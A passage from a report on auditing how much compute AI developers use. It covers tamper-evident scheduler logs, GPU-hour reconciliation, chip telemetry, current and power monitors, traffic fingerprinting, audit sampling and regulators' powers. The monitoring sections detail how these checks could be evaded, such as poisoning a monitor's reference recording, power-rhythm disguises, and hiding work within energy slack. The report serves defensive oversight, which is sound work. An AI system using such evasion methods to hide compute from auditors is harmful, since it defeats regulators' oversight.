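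Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest log operator can show different versions of the log to different people. A developer could likewise keep two sets of job records, giving the root of one to the regulator and the root of the other to the auditor. Each set would pass a check against its own root. The auditor should therefore get the root from the regulator, not the developer. Publishing every root would also work.

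Certificate Transparency would also be hard to copy in full because certificates are public, while job records are confidential. Outsiders can read the certificate logs and look for mistakes. *CAs Are Issuing Broken Certificates Again* describes how the company SSLMate found faulty certificates with a 51-terabyte database of every log's contents. With job records, outsiders could check that no entries had been changed or removed, but not whether the entries made sense.

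Certificate issuers also have a strong reason to log every certificate, because browsers are meant to reject any that are missing from the logs. An AI model works just as well if some of its training jobs are missing from a log. A developer could program its scheduler to refuse any job without a log entry, but the developer could also remove that rule.

### What secure logging costs

Nitro logs system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, so its speed tests involved a far heavier load than job records would create. Zhao and colleagues report that it performed 10 to 25 times better than earlier systems under stress and 2 to 10 times better in more ordinary use. Under stress, Nitro lost at most 2.2% of its log data, while QuickLog2, an earlier tamper-evident system, lost between 31% and 98%. An auditor should ask about such losses, because an overloaded system can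 drop entries before it protects them.

A cluster's job log is much less demanding. A cluster that runs a million jobs a month and records each job's submission, start and end would log 3 million entries in that time, or about 1.2 a second on average. The table shows how long different systems would take to process a month's entries at their measured speeds.

| System | Measured speed | Time for 3 million entries |
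|---|---|---|
| Nakrani, hash chain | 22 to 39 microseconds per entry | 1 to 2 minutes |
| Crosby and Wallach, signed Merkle tree | 1,750 entries per second | 29 minutes |
| Beshane, signed entries held in memory at first | 27,193 entries per second | 2 minutes |
| Beshane, each entry forced to disk | About 242 entries per second | 3.4 hours |

The last two rows come from *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026), which tested a log of automated policy decisions on a single computer. Computers normally hold new data in memory for a moment before writing them to disk, so a crash can destroy the latest entries. Forcing each entry to disk immediately avoids this, but was over a hundred times slower in the test.

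Even the slow setting could handle about 200 times the cluster's average load. It could fall behind if a researcher submitted 10,000 small jobs at once, which would take about 41 seconds to log. The operator could avoid the delay by writing entries to disk in groups.

Checking also takes little time. Nakrani's library verified 100,000 entries in 1.21 seconds, so a month's log would take about 36 seconds. Crosby and Wallach's test log held 80 million entries, equivalent to more than two years of this cluster's activity. If each entry were 2 kB, the log would grow by 6 GB a month, which is far less than a single checkpoint of a large model.

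These estimates leave out the staff time needed to install the system, guard its keys and deal with failed checks. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe the effort of adding such a log to existing training software as modest, but they did not measure it.

### Errors and changes that hashes miss

A lodged root can't correct an entry that was false from the start, but it makes lying harder because the developer has to decide early whether to lie. In the Atlas 3 example, the model passed the 10^26 threshold only if an abandoned branch of 7.5 million GPU-hours counted. While that branch was running, the developer may not have known that the total would be so close to the threshold. It could shorten the record in an ordinary database a year later, but with a lodged root it would have had to falsify the record before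 knowing whether it needed to.

The log also can't show a job that the developer never entered. The section "Whether all the work is in the records" covers missing jobs.

The developer can also change an entry without leaving a trace before it lodges the root that covers it. If it lodges a root every hour, it has up to an hour to do this. It has much longer for a large training job if the scheduler logs the job only at the end. Atlas 3's pre-training took 50 million GPU-hours, or about ten weeks on 30,000 GPUs. With a single entry at the end, the developer would have had those ten weeks to decide what to write. An entry at the start and another every day would leave it at most a day.

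A log that began late has a similar weakness. A developer could load five years of old job records into a Merkle tree, but the root would prove only that nobody had changed them since they were loaded.

### Signatures at submission and completion

Digital signatures can show who vouched for an entry. When a researcher submits a job, the submission program can sign the command, the account, the purpose label and the number of GPUs requested. When the job ends, the scheduler can sign the list of nodes and the start and end times. If each node also signs a record of the hours it spent on the job, anyone who wants to make the job look shorter has to control the keys of hundreds of machines.

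Signing at submission fixes the label before anyone knows how the job will turn out. It also lets the auditor check that every signed submission has a matching completion or cancellation. If a submission has neither, the job may still be running, the scheduler may have had a fault, or someone may have deleted the entry.

Beshane's system also returns a signed receipt for each entry, which includes a sequence number and records whether the entry had reached the disk. On a cluster, researchers could keep the receipts for their own jobs. If an entry later disappeared, its receipt would be evidence that it had existed. An auditor could ask several researchers for receipts and look up the jobs in the log, and a whistle-blower could volunteer receipts.

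However, the developer would normally hold most of the signing keys, so it could sign false entries. Beshane notes that a dishonest signer can also create a second version of the log or drop entries before a signed batch covers them. Detecting this requires an outside witness or someone who kept a receipt.

### Corrections

Some changes to job records are legitimate. In the earlier example of a runaway Slurm job, an administrator's repair left the recorded running time at zero, and somebody should restore the missing 24,576 GPU-hours.

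To correct an error in a tamper-evident log, the administrator leaves the wrong entry in place and adds a new one. The new entry should identify the old one and give the correct end time, the reason for the correction, the evidence for it and the name of the person who approved it. The compute total then uses the corrected figure, and the auditor can see both entries.

This also makes corrections easy to review, because the auditor can list every one that lowered a job's GPU-hours or changed its recorded purpose from training to something else.

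A company may have to delete a former employee's name, so the log can use staff numbers, with the names kept in a separate table that the company can edit.

### Tools for schedulers and training programs

Some of the available software attaches to training programs and data tools, not to schedulers. Ojewale and colleagues released a free library that works with the training software of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The library adds an entry to a hash chain when a fine-tuning run starts, saves a checkpoint or ends. Staff can add approvals to the same chain. These entries would help an auditor trace a model's checkpoints, but they don't replace the scheduler's record of GPU time.

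AuditWeave records steps in data processing and in the use of AI models. Nakrani compares it with several related tools and says tamper-evident storage is not a main design goal of MLflow, an experiment tracker, or OpenLineage, a standard for tracking how data are processed.

An operator could build a tamper-evident log for Slurm from existing features. Slurm can send a message to Kafka when each job starts and ends, and a small program could add these messages to a Merkle tree and deposit the root hash with an outside party every hour. On Kubernetes, the entries could come from the API audit log. Developers may have built something similar for internal security, so an auditor should ask which job records they already hash or sign, since when, and who outside the company holds the digests.

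## Whether all the work is in the records

Job records are complete if they include every use of the machines. Even a tamper-evident log can't prove completeness, because it has no entry for work the scheduler never handled.

Apart from records that the operator purged or an outage destroyed, work can be missing for four main reasons:

- **Machines outside the scheduler.** Operators take nodes out of service for repairs and tests. The scheduler then sends them no jobs, but engineers can still run programs on them.
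- **Direct logins.** An administrator can log in to a node and start a program without submitting a job.
- **A second cluster.** The developer may have another data centre with its own scheduler and database.
- **Rented capacity.** Work on a cloud company's machines may appear only in that company's records.

None of this requires bad faith. Ai2's use of a government supercomputer for Olmo 3's synthetic data is an innocent example.

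*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides checking compliance with AI rules into four subgoals. Subgoal 1A is to verify that declared uses of computing are accurate, and 1B is to verify that they have the properties the rules require. Subgoal 2A is to verify that known data centres have no large undeclared uses, and 2B is to verify that nobody has a hidden data centre. The paper covers agreements between states and work that occupies thousands of chips for months, but the same division applies to an audit of one company. Job records can contribute a good deal to 2A, but they are no help with a data centre the auditor doesn't know about.

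### Adding up one cluster's GPU-hours

On a single cluster, every GPU is either allocated to a job, idle or out of service. Over any period, therefore:

installed GPUs × hours = job time + idle time + downtime

All three terms on the right are in GPU-hours. Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s and an auditor examines 90 days, or 2,160 hours.

| Item | Share | GPU-hours (millions) |
|---|---|---|
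| Job time | 88% | 190.08 |
| Idle time | 7% | 15.12 |
| Downtime | 5% | 10.80 |
| Installed capacity | 100% | 216.00 |

The 7% of capacity outside jobs is enough for a large training run, even though it is smaller than the 15–17% in the two Meta clusters that Kokolis and colleagues studied. It amounts to 15.12 million GPU-hours, or 7,000 GPUs running for the whole 90 days. At 40% utilisation, those GPUs could perform 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the European threshold. The GPU time is also about half of what Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B.

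A larger run would be harder to hide, because reaching 10^26 FLOP at the same utilisation takes about 70 million GPU-hours, nearly three times the idle time and downtime combined. For this cluster, the table alone is therefore decent evidence against a hidden run that passes the Californian threshold by itself, but no evidence against one that passes the European threshold.

Even that conclusion depends on where the figures came from. If the developer calculates idle time by subtracting everything else from the installed capacity, the two sides always match. Slurm's reporting command, `sreport`, can break down a cluster's time in much this way, but it relies on the scheduler's records, so it would count a node that someone used through a direct login as idle or down.

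The auditor should therefore get as many terms as possible from other sources. Delivery notes and a physical count can establish how many GPUs the developer had and when it installed them. This check matters because an inventory that left out 2,000 GPUs would remove 4.3 million GPU-hours from both sides, and the sum would still balance. Repair tickets can support the downtime figure. Idle time is harder to confirm because it leaves no paperwork, so the auditor needs evidence from the machines themselves.

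The sum also can't detect work hidden inside the hours of a recorded job. If a training program shares a GPU allocated to a customer-service job, all of that GPU's hours are already in the table, so the sum doesn't change.

### What cloud providers can confirm

If the developer rented its machines, the cloud provider also has records, and it has a reason to keep them accurate because it bills by the hour. Heim, Fist and colleagues (*Governing Through the Cloud*, 2024) used interviews and privacy policies to find out what cloud providers collect.

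| Data | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address and payment details | Yes | Much of it |
| Hardware requested and hours used | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use and network traffic of a cluster | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, by changing how the work runs, probably at a cost in speed |
| Activity of the chips in each node | Some do | As above |
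| Code, training data and settings | No | Not applicable |

Heim and colleagues separate measuring how much compute a customer used from classifying what it was used for, such as training or inference. They call the measurement "compute accounting", a term Baker and colleagues use for all of subgoal 2A. Billing records are good evidence of how much compute was used. Classifying the work requires more deduction, and Heim and colleagues consider it likely to be feasible only for large-scale pre-training and inference.

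To check whether the developer's job records are complete, the auditor can start by comparing their total GPU-hours with the total the provider billed. If the provider billed 6 million GPU-hours and the job records for those machines add up to 4.5 million, the other 1.5 million must be idle time, downtime or work missing from the records. The provider's readings of chip activity, if it kept them, would show which of those hours were busy.

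The main weakness is that the auditor may not find every compute provider the developer used. A developer could rent through a subsidiary or under another name, and the customer's identity is the easiest part of a provider's data to falsify. The developer's payments are therefore a better starting point than the providers' customer records. The auditor can also compare the total GPU-hours with what the company spent on chips and rentals.

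A developer that owns its data centres has no invoice from an outside provider. Heim and colleagues note that the most advanced AI research takes place at or with the largest cloud companies, and they want a company that supplies its own compute to have the same duties as one that supplies others. Those duties would produce the records, but the records would come from the developer itself and so lack the independence that makes an outside provider's invoice valuable.

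### Readings from the chips

Nvidia's chips measure their own power draw, temperature and activity, and most clusters already collect some of these readings. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses such readings to detect training. It was 98.2% accurate overall, though less accurate against the hardest disguises, and it detected at least 99.6% of training on nodes of up to eight GPUs. An auditor could apply such a classifier to nodes that the job records list as idle.

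These results hold only if the readings are genuine. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that even the H100 has no sealed log of its own use, and that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress its counters. The readings are therefore good evidence about a cloud customer who can't control the host, but much weaker evidence about a developer who runs the whole cluster. Even then, they can expose accidental gaps in the scheduler logs, such as a test run that nobody submitted to the scheduler.

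Monfared and colleagues studied substitute tests that don't rely on the counters. In one, the auditor sends the GPU a puzzle with a known solving time, such as a large matrix multiplication, and measures how long the answer takes. A GPU that is busy with other work answers late. Another test checks whether data are in the GPU's own fast memory, where a hidden model would also need room. Monfared and colleagues present the results as indicators of use, not proof. The puzzles also consume power, and an auditor would have to test all the supposedly idle GPUs at the same moment, because otherwise a free one could answer for a busy one.

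### A current probe on one GPU

An auditor can measure the electricity a GPU draws without relying on the developer's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a newer relative of the H100, and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. Training stood out mainly because it includes a step that updates the weights, which inference lacks.

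That approach requires examples of training, and its classifier may fail on a disguise that the examples don't include. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested the opposite approach, also on one H200, using a monitor that learns only what the permitted work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. The permitted work was idling and two parts of inference, reading prompts and generating answers, while training was prohibited.

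Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current in 62 runs and divided the recordings into five-second windows. The monitor scores how unusual each window looks. The threshold is the score that 5% of windows exceed in separate recordings of permitted work. During continuous monitoring, an alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows with prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways that were new to it. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid training episodes lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes within declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 complete episodes, typically 3 seconds after training began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but most of that time was idle and only 28 minutes were inference, so the true false-alarm rate during inference could be as high as about six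 an hour.

#### When the reference recording is wrong

The monitor's accuracy depends on its recordings of permitted work, which Kimpson calls the reference. If the reference lacks a permitted activity altogether, the failure is obvious. When the reference contained only answer generation, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the GPU was idle.

If the operator trains a model while the auditor is recording the reference, some training windows will be among the recordings used to set the threshold. Their high scores can raise the threshold until hidden training no longer exceeds it. Adding 18 training windows to 340 genuine ones was enough to hide the disguised run that most resembled permitted work. The auditor may not notice the problem because the corrupted monitor, like a working one, raised no alarms during declared work.

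An auditor can test for this by running known training and checking that the monitor flags it. The test has to resemble the disguised work the auditor is worried about, because in the case with 18 added windows, the monitor still flagged over 99% of ordinary, undisguised training and would have passed an ordinary test. The auditor also has to control what runs during the reference recording, and should record on several days. In a rough check, a monitor using a reference from four minutes of a single run flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

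#### Combining the monitor with job records

Job records can supply the monitor with a declaration of what each GPU is doing. If the records list a node as idle or answering customers' questions from 02:00 to 08:00, the monitor can check those hours. An alarm shows only that the GPU did something undeclared. In the tests, non-AI programs set off the alarm almost constantly, so the auditor would still have to ask what ran.

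The combination works much less well on nodes where the records list training. Most large AI clusters run many legitimate training jobs, and the reference would have to include them. When Kimpson added training, at 7% of the total, to the part of the reference the monitor learns from, the monitor no longer flagged any of a separate fine-tuning run. For the same reason, it would probably fail to flag an unrecorded training run on a node with a recorded one.

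Monitoring a real cluster would be harder because of its size. At one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours, 100,000 monitored GPUs would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. An auditor could instead monitor a random sample of nodes, or investigate only when alarms occur on many neighbouring GPUs together, but nobody has measured how well either would work. Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. The experiment also did not test one probe on several GPUs, or disguises that adapt to the monitor. It is strong evidence that current reveals undeclared training on one well-characterised GPU, but weak evidence about a cluster running thousands of different jobs.

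### Power readings from a whole data centre

One meter on the main supply would be far more practical than a probe on every GPU. In a large training run, thousands of GPUs calculate together and then pause together to exchange results, about once a second, so the power draw of the whole run rises and falls in a regular rhythm that single-GPU runs mostly lack.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for finding this rhythm and following it as it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

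The most effective disguise tested hid up to 73% of the five-minute periods. Over a whole day, the method still caught 87% of such runs, with false alarms in about 0.1% of days. In a test with a small language model, training with the disguise took 93% more compute to reach the same result. A developer that used it would therefore have to hide almost twice as many GPU-hours.

Single-GPU experiments understate these signals. On one fully loaded A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that the rhythm changed the power draw by only about 0.4%, since a single card has no other cards to wait for. The simulations assume a power drop of around 30% during each exchange, based on published measurements of larger systems. But all the data-centre readings were simulated, and the model of inference in particular has not been compared with real measurements.

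The simulation also differs from the case in the table above. Its hidden run normally had 90% of the computing power, and at least 20% in the tests with smaller shares. The simulation treated eight much smaller training and fine-tuning runs as permitted background. A run on 7,000 of 100,000 GPUs would have 7%, less than any target Kimpson and colleagues tested, and its rhythm would be one of many on a cluster full of declared training. With a separate meter for each row of machines, the run would make up a larger share of what the meters on its rows measure, unless the developer spread it thinly over the building.

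Some equipment that isn't training a model produces a similar rhythm in its power draw, including servers that only process prompts. A large battery between the meter and the machines could smooth out the rhythm, and operators may install one just to protect the power grid.

### How much work a power meter can't rule out

An auditor might hope to skip the question of what ran and simply compare the cluster's total energy use with the energy that the recorded jobs should have needed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work such a comparison would miss. The energy that a meter measures is:

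E = r_d × C_d + r_h × C_h + E_0

C_d and C_h are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r_d and r_h are the energy that each of those operations takes, and E_0 is overhead such as idle power. The meter gives only E. Even if the auditor knows C_d from the job and training records, r_d can vary. On an A100, a 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly depending on the numbers involved. The auditor has to accept any total that honest work could have produced, so a developer whose declared work took little energy could use the difference for hidden work. The most it could hide is:

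C_h = [(highest r_d − lowest r_d) × C_d + uncertainty in E_0] ÷ lowest r_h

The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. In the worst case, declared work uses 42% of the GPU's capacity, and the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use an 8-bit format that runs twice as fast. This is a theoretical limit. In real pairs of runs that used the same energy, the most work Kimpson and colleagues hid was 41% of capacity.

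The limit is considerably lower if the auditor has more information. It falls to 34% of capacity if the auditor re-runs the declared work, which job records could naturally guide, and measures its energy. It falls to 7.1% if the hidden work consists of realistic language-model calculations, and to 5.9% if the auditor can also assume that the card was never cold. All three figures require the auditor to know the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method can observe from outside.

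Kimpson and colleagues leave open what the limit would be for a whole data centre. If 5.9% applied to the 100,000 H100s in the example, it would come to 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP over 90 days, more than four times the European threshold. Total energy is therefore too imprecise to show that job records are complete on a cluster of this size.

A meter works much better for checking that machines listed as idle are idle. In the same experiments, an A100 with no declared work drew 63 to 96 watts. The fully loaded A100 in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* drew about 370 watts. If 7,000 such cards were training while the records listed them as idle, they would draw roughly 2 megawatts more than expected. An auditor metering the main supply could easily mistake that for variation in the declared work, but meters covering only the idle racks would show about four times the expected draw. This check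 needs no classifier and carries over to clusters better than the single-GPU tests of what a chip is running, though it covers only machines listed as idle.

### Traffic in and out of the cluster

Hidden training is of little use to a developer unless its results go somewhere. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a proposal from researchers at Oxford and elsewhere, would record a fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a data centre:

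1. A device on each outside connection calculates a hash of the data passing through. It also overwrites parts of the traffic that could carry hidden messages, and evens out the timing.
2. The device sends the auditor only the hashes. An optical splitter lets the developer see that nothing else goes out on that line.
3. The developer stores the original data.
4. The auditor later picks some of the hashes. The developer delivers the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the declared work and checks that it produces the recorded output.

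The proposal covers the first three steps and leaves the re-running to other research. The auditor could check that declared work happened as described and that no traffic came from undeclared work, so the proposal serves subgoals 1A and 2A of Baker and colleagues. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

The device would make a secretly trained model hard to take out of the data centre, though it wouldn't prevent the training. If the developer served the model to customers from the data centre, its answers would not match a re-run of the declared model. Someone could still carry out a storage drive, so the proposal also depends on guards or cameras at the building. A model that stayed inside and only helped the company's own researchers might produce very little traffic.

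Unlike power readings, the fingerprints don't depend on what training looks like on a particular chip, so a result from one GPU doesn't have to hold for 100,000. But the volume of traffic is large, and the developer has to store all of it for as long as an auditor might ask for it. Nobody has yet worked out how to re-run AI work exactly at this scale, either.

Incoming traffic could be as useful as outgoing traffic for an audit of training compute. If a developer trains part of a model on a second cluster, it has to transfer the checkpoint to the first, and the checkpoint for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B is 810 GB. The fingerprints would show when a file of that size arrived. The auditor could then look for the recorded job that produced it, even without knowing that the second cluster existed.

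Baker and colleagues judge that technical checks on power or network traffic will probably remain possible to circumvent until researchers make substantial progress. For hidden data centres, they list satellite images, suppliers' information, inspections and financial audits as supplementary evidence. They also recommend whistleblower programmes and interviews, which need no new technology and could reveal any of the four kinds of missing work. How well these would work depends on how many employees know about the hidden work and how loyal they are. It would be difficult to hide a three-month run on 7,000 GPUs from the engineers who repair the machines.

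## How an audit of job records would be run

There is no official procedure for auditing a cluster's job records. The most detailed public proposal is *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, by Dean and Larsen (2026), who want AI companies to slow down and outsiders to be able to check that they have. They propose that each company log everything its chips do, publish a breakdown every two weeks and have an outside auditor verify it. The breakdown would show how a company divides its compute, not how much went into one model, but an audit of one model could use much of the same process.

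### Dean and Larsen's proposal

The company would first build a database of all its workloads. Every entry would include the GPU-hours, chip type and time window, along with other fields that depend on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | User field | Other main fields |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner | Code, datasets, links to whatever started the job and whatever it started |
| Serving customers | API key or login | Model, number of tokens, whether the results feed into training |
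| Internal use of models | API key | The same, with links to any research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | Owner | Model, number of tokens, links to the workloads it monitors |

The links are a good idea, because an AI agent can now launch jobs that no employee submitted. But research entries have no field for the model. In Dean and Larsen's example, the entry for one employee's 96,000-GPU-hour job lists a program, `train.py`, and a dataset, `web-mix-v9`, but not what the job trained. That may be enough to classify the job as research. To calculate one model's total, an auditor would also need the checkpoints that the job read and wrote.

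The company then converts its GPU-hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and uses AI classifiers and staff to sort the work into "capabilities" and "non-capabilities". Capabilities work is anything that helps make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Dean and Larsen concede that this category is hard to define precisely. The company also estimates its idle compute, including spare machines and racks not yet in use. In Dean and Larsen's example breakdown, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers and 4% to other research, while 7% is idle.

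Each fortnightly disclosure would include this breakdown, the method behind it, the chip conversion rates, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random with probability in proportion to their compute. A two-week cycle would suit an auditor of job records because Prometheus deletes chip readings after 15 days by default, so most of them would be gone before an annual audit.

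Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version would not withstand a company under strong pressure to cheat, but that extra measures could hold the error to about 6% even then, a figure they estimated without a trial. They also warn that under stricter reporting rules, executives could still lie, or staff could hide work from executives. A company could also game the measure without lying outright, for instance by moving work to outside compute or by stretching the definition of non-capabilities research. When Larsen and Dean (2026) reposted the proposal on the blog of their research group, the AI Futures Project, they added that they had published it fairly quickly and were not very confident in any particular detail.

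An error of 6% might be tolerable for their purpose. They discuss a 15% cap on capabilities research. If the error is 6% of all compute, a company that reported 15% might really be at 21%. For a single model, the same error could be very large. The 100,000-GPU cluster in the previous section could supply 216 million GPU-hours over 90 days. Six per cent of that is 13 million GPU-hours, or about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, which is nearly twice the European threshold.

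#### Other proposals from 2026

A week earlier, Lifland (2026) made the general case for such disclosures in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. Lifland argues that a company can evade almost any rule about AI development by breaking it on compute that nobody monitors. Even a regulator that requires safeguards on every model, or approval before every training run, therefore needs to know what all the chips are doing. Auditors would have to check that the compute they can see is divided among uses as the company claims, and that there is no other compute. Lifland reports medium confidence in these arguments.

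The argument also applies to training compute, but an accurate breakdown doesn't show how much compute was used to train each model. A company could report its capabilities research accurately while attributing half of one model's training to another model, and the breakdown would not change.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) suggests that companies devote a minimum share of compute to safety research and publish the code and results. A regulator would then have less need to separate safety from capabilities research, which the proposal calls very difficult because most research will probably be a mixture of the two. Few developers would agree to publish the code of every job they want to exclude from a model's total, but they could accept a similar default of counting a doubtful job unless the developer shows that it should be excluded.

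Other groups have made narrower or more conditional proposals. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, would encourage companies to move compute away from automated AI research only if that research passed a risk threshold. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation on AI's role in developing new models.

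### The order of work

An audit of one model could combine Dean and Larsen's sampling with the lineage search described earlier:

1. The developer exports its job records for the whole period and deposits a hash of them with the auditor.
2. The auditor compares the total GPU-hours with the installed capacity, invoices and any physical evidence.
3. Starting from the released weights, the auditor traces the jobs that count towards the model.
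4. The auditor checks every very large job outside that list and draws a random sample of the rest.
5. The auditor converts the counted GPU-hours to operations and reports a range.

The developer would need to hand over the records before learning which jobs were in the sample. Otherwise, it could alter the records of only those jobs.

### Drawing the sample

The auditor should draw jobs with probability proportional to their GPU-hours. If three jobs used 600, 300 and 100 GPU-hours, the auditor numbers the hours from 1 to 1,000 and picks a number at random. Picking 742 selects the second job, which covers hours 601 to 900. Financial auditors use the same method, called monetary-unit sampling, to check invoices of very different sizes.

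The auditor would draw jobs for checking with probability proportional to their GPU-hours, because most jobs on an AI cluster are tiny and equal-chance draws would rarely include the large ones. If one mislabelled run used 5% of the GPU time on a cluster with 20,000 jobs, 59 draws weighted by GPU-hours would have a 95% chance of including it, compared with 0.3% if every job were equally likely to be drawn.

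Two quantities determine how many draws the auditor needs. One is f, the share of the GPU-hours that carry a false label. The other is q, the probability that a reviewer who looks at a mislabelled job recognises it. Each draw then has a probability of fq of exposing a false label, and the chance of missing all of them in n draws is:

(1 − fq)^n

| Mislabelled share (f) | Chance of recognition (q) | Draws for 95% detection |
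|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 59 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 119 |
| 1% | 1 | 299 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 598 |

The formula does not depend on the size of the cluster, so 59 draws are as informative about 500 million GPU-hours as about 5 million. But the same f represents more work when the total is larger, so the auditor should start from the number of GPU-hours that would change the finding. The invented model Atlas 3 was about 1.5 million GPU-hours below the 10^26 threshold, not counting abandoned work and evaluation. If the auditor has excluded 50 million GPU-hours of other jobs, f should be set at 3%. Detecting that share with 95% probability takes 99 draws if reviewers always recognise a false label and 199 if they do so half the time.

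By the same formula, if f is 5%, the 30 project descriptions in one of Dean and Larsen's disclosures would have a 79% chance of including a mislabelled project. If readers recognised only half of such projects, they would have a 53% chance of exposing one. Half may be too optimistic, since a company writes its own descriptions and readers can't inspect the code. On the other hand, the sample covers only non-capabilities work. If that work uses 4% of the company's compute, as other research does in their example, an f of 5% is 0.2% of the company's total compute.

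Repeating the exercise every two weeks would give 180 draws over six disclosures, raising the chance of spotting a false label from 53% to 99% if each review is an independent chance to spot one. If one convincing cover story applies to all the false jobs, a reviewer who believes it once will probably believe it every time, and the chance of detection will be lower than 99%.

#### Estimating q

Most of the uncertainty is in q, which the auditor can measure. Before the review, the auditor gives reviewers a set of jobs whose purpose is known, with some of the labels deliberately changed. If they catch 14 of 20 changed labels, q is about 0.7, and detecting an f of 5% takes 85 draws. Twenty jobs give only a rough estimate, and it will be too high if the test jobs are easier to recognise than genuinely disguised ones. Assuming a q of 0.5 for planning would be cautious compared with a measured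 0.7.

#### When a sample finds something

One false label proves that f isn't zero but isn't enough to estimate its size well. Suppose the auditor makes 119 draws from the 50 million excluded GPU-hours and three are uncounted work on Atlas 3. The best estimate of f is 2.5%, or about 1.3 million GPU-hours. At 95% confidence, f could be as high as 6.4%, or 3.2 million GPU-hours, even if reviewers recognised every false label. That upper limit is more than the 1.5 million margin, so the auditor could not confirm that the model had stayed below the threshold and would have to check many more jobs.

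### What a reviewer examines

A reviewer would first recalculate each sampled job's GPU-hours from the nodes it used and how long it ran. The reviewer would then apply the consistency tests described earlier to the program, the files the job read and wrote, and any tickets or budget requests from the time. The reviewer should also ask the job's owner to describe it before revealing which records look odd.

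The reviewer then marks the job as counting towards the model, not counting, or unresolved. It is safest to treat unresolved jobs as mislabelled in the sampling calculation, because otherwise a developer could improve its result by losing the records of jobs that would count against it.

If a review takes half a day on average, reviewing 119 jobs would take one person about 60 working days, or three people about a month. Many reviews would be quicker because large jobs come up more than once. The slow reviews would mostly be of experiments that no file links to a model.

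### How much access an auditor needs

The sampling works only if the auditor, not the developer, chooses the jobs and can read their files. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) for audits of safety and security at the leading developers, and includes compute allocation among the information auditors should be able to see. The last column of the table is a rough translation of these levels into access to job records.

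| Level | Description by Brundage and colleagues | Job records |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Time-limited audit that relies heavily on information from the company; the peak of current practice | The developer exports a list of jobs and answers questions |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of the whole organisation | The auditor runs the queries, picks the sample, reads code and logs, and interviews staff |
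| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, up to continuous verification that rules out material deception | The auditor can also show that entries were true when written and that no work is missing |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. That fits the evidence on job records. With a cooperative developer, an auditor could carry out the whole sampling procedure today, but the physical checks that would expose a developer determined to lie, such as Kimpson's current monitor, have worked only on single GPUs, not whole clusters.

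*How to pace the US frontier* goes further than AAL-2 in proposing that auditors act like privileged employees, with extensive access inside the company. They could look up a job on the day it ran, while the logs still existed and the researcher remembered it.

The developer could begin some of this work internally. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) covers in-house teams, outside firms and combinations of the two, with reviews ranging from annual to continuous. An internal team could sample jobs every two weeks and keep the evidence, and an outside auditor could later repeat some of its reviews. The internal team's findings would be weak evidence on their own, because its members work for the developer.

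### What authorities can demand

None of the three laws with compute thresholds requires an outside audit of job records, but some make it easier than others for an authority to request the records itself.

| | European Union | California | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the authority receives | Notification with the estimated compute | Risk summaries and incident reports | Risk summaries, incident reports and a disclosure statement |
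| Route to job records | Request for information | No specific power; possibly a lawsuit | Possibly a new rule; otherwise a lawsuit |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The European Commission is in the strongest position to run such an audit. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it request a provider's technical documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so and request access to source code. Neither article mentions scheduler logs, but the Commission's guidelines accept GPU-hours as a basis for estimating compute, so a provider that used GPU-hours for its estimate would find it hard to argue that they are irrelevant. The Commission can also fine a provider that answers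 a request with misleading information.

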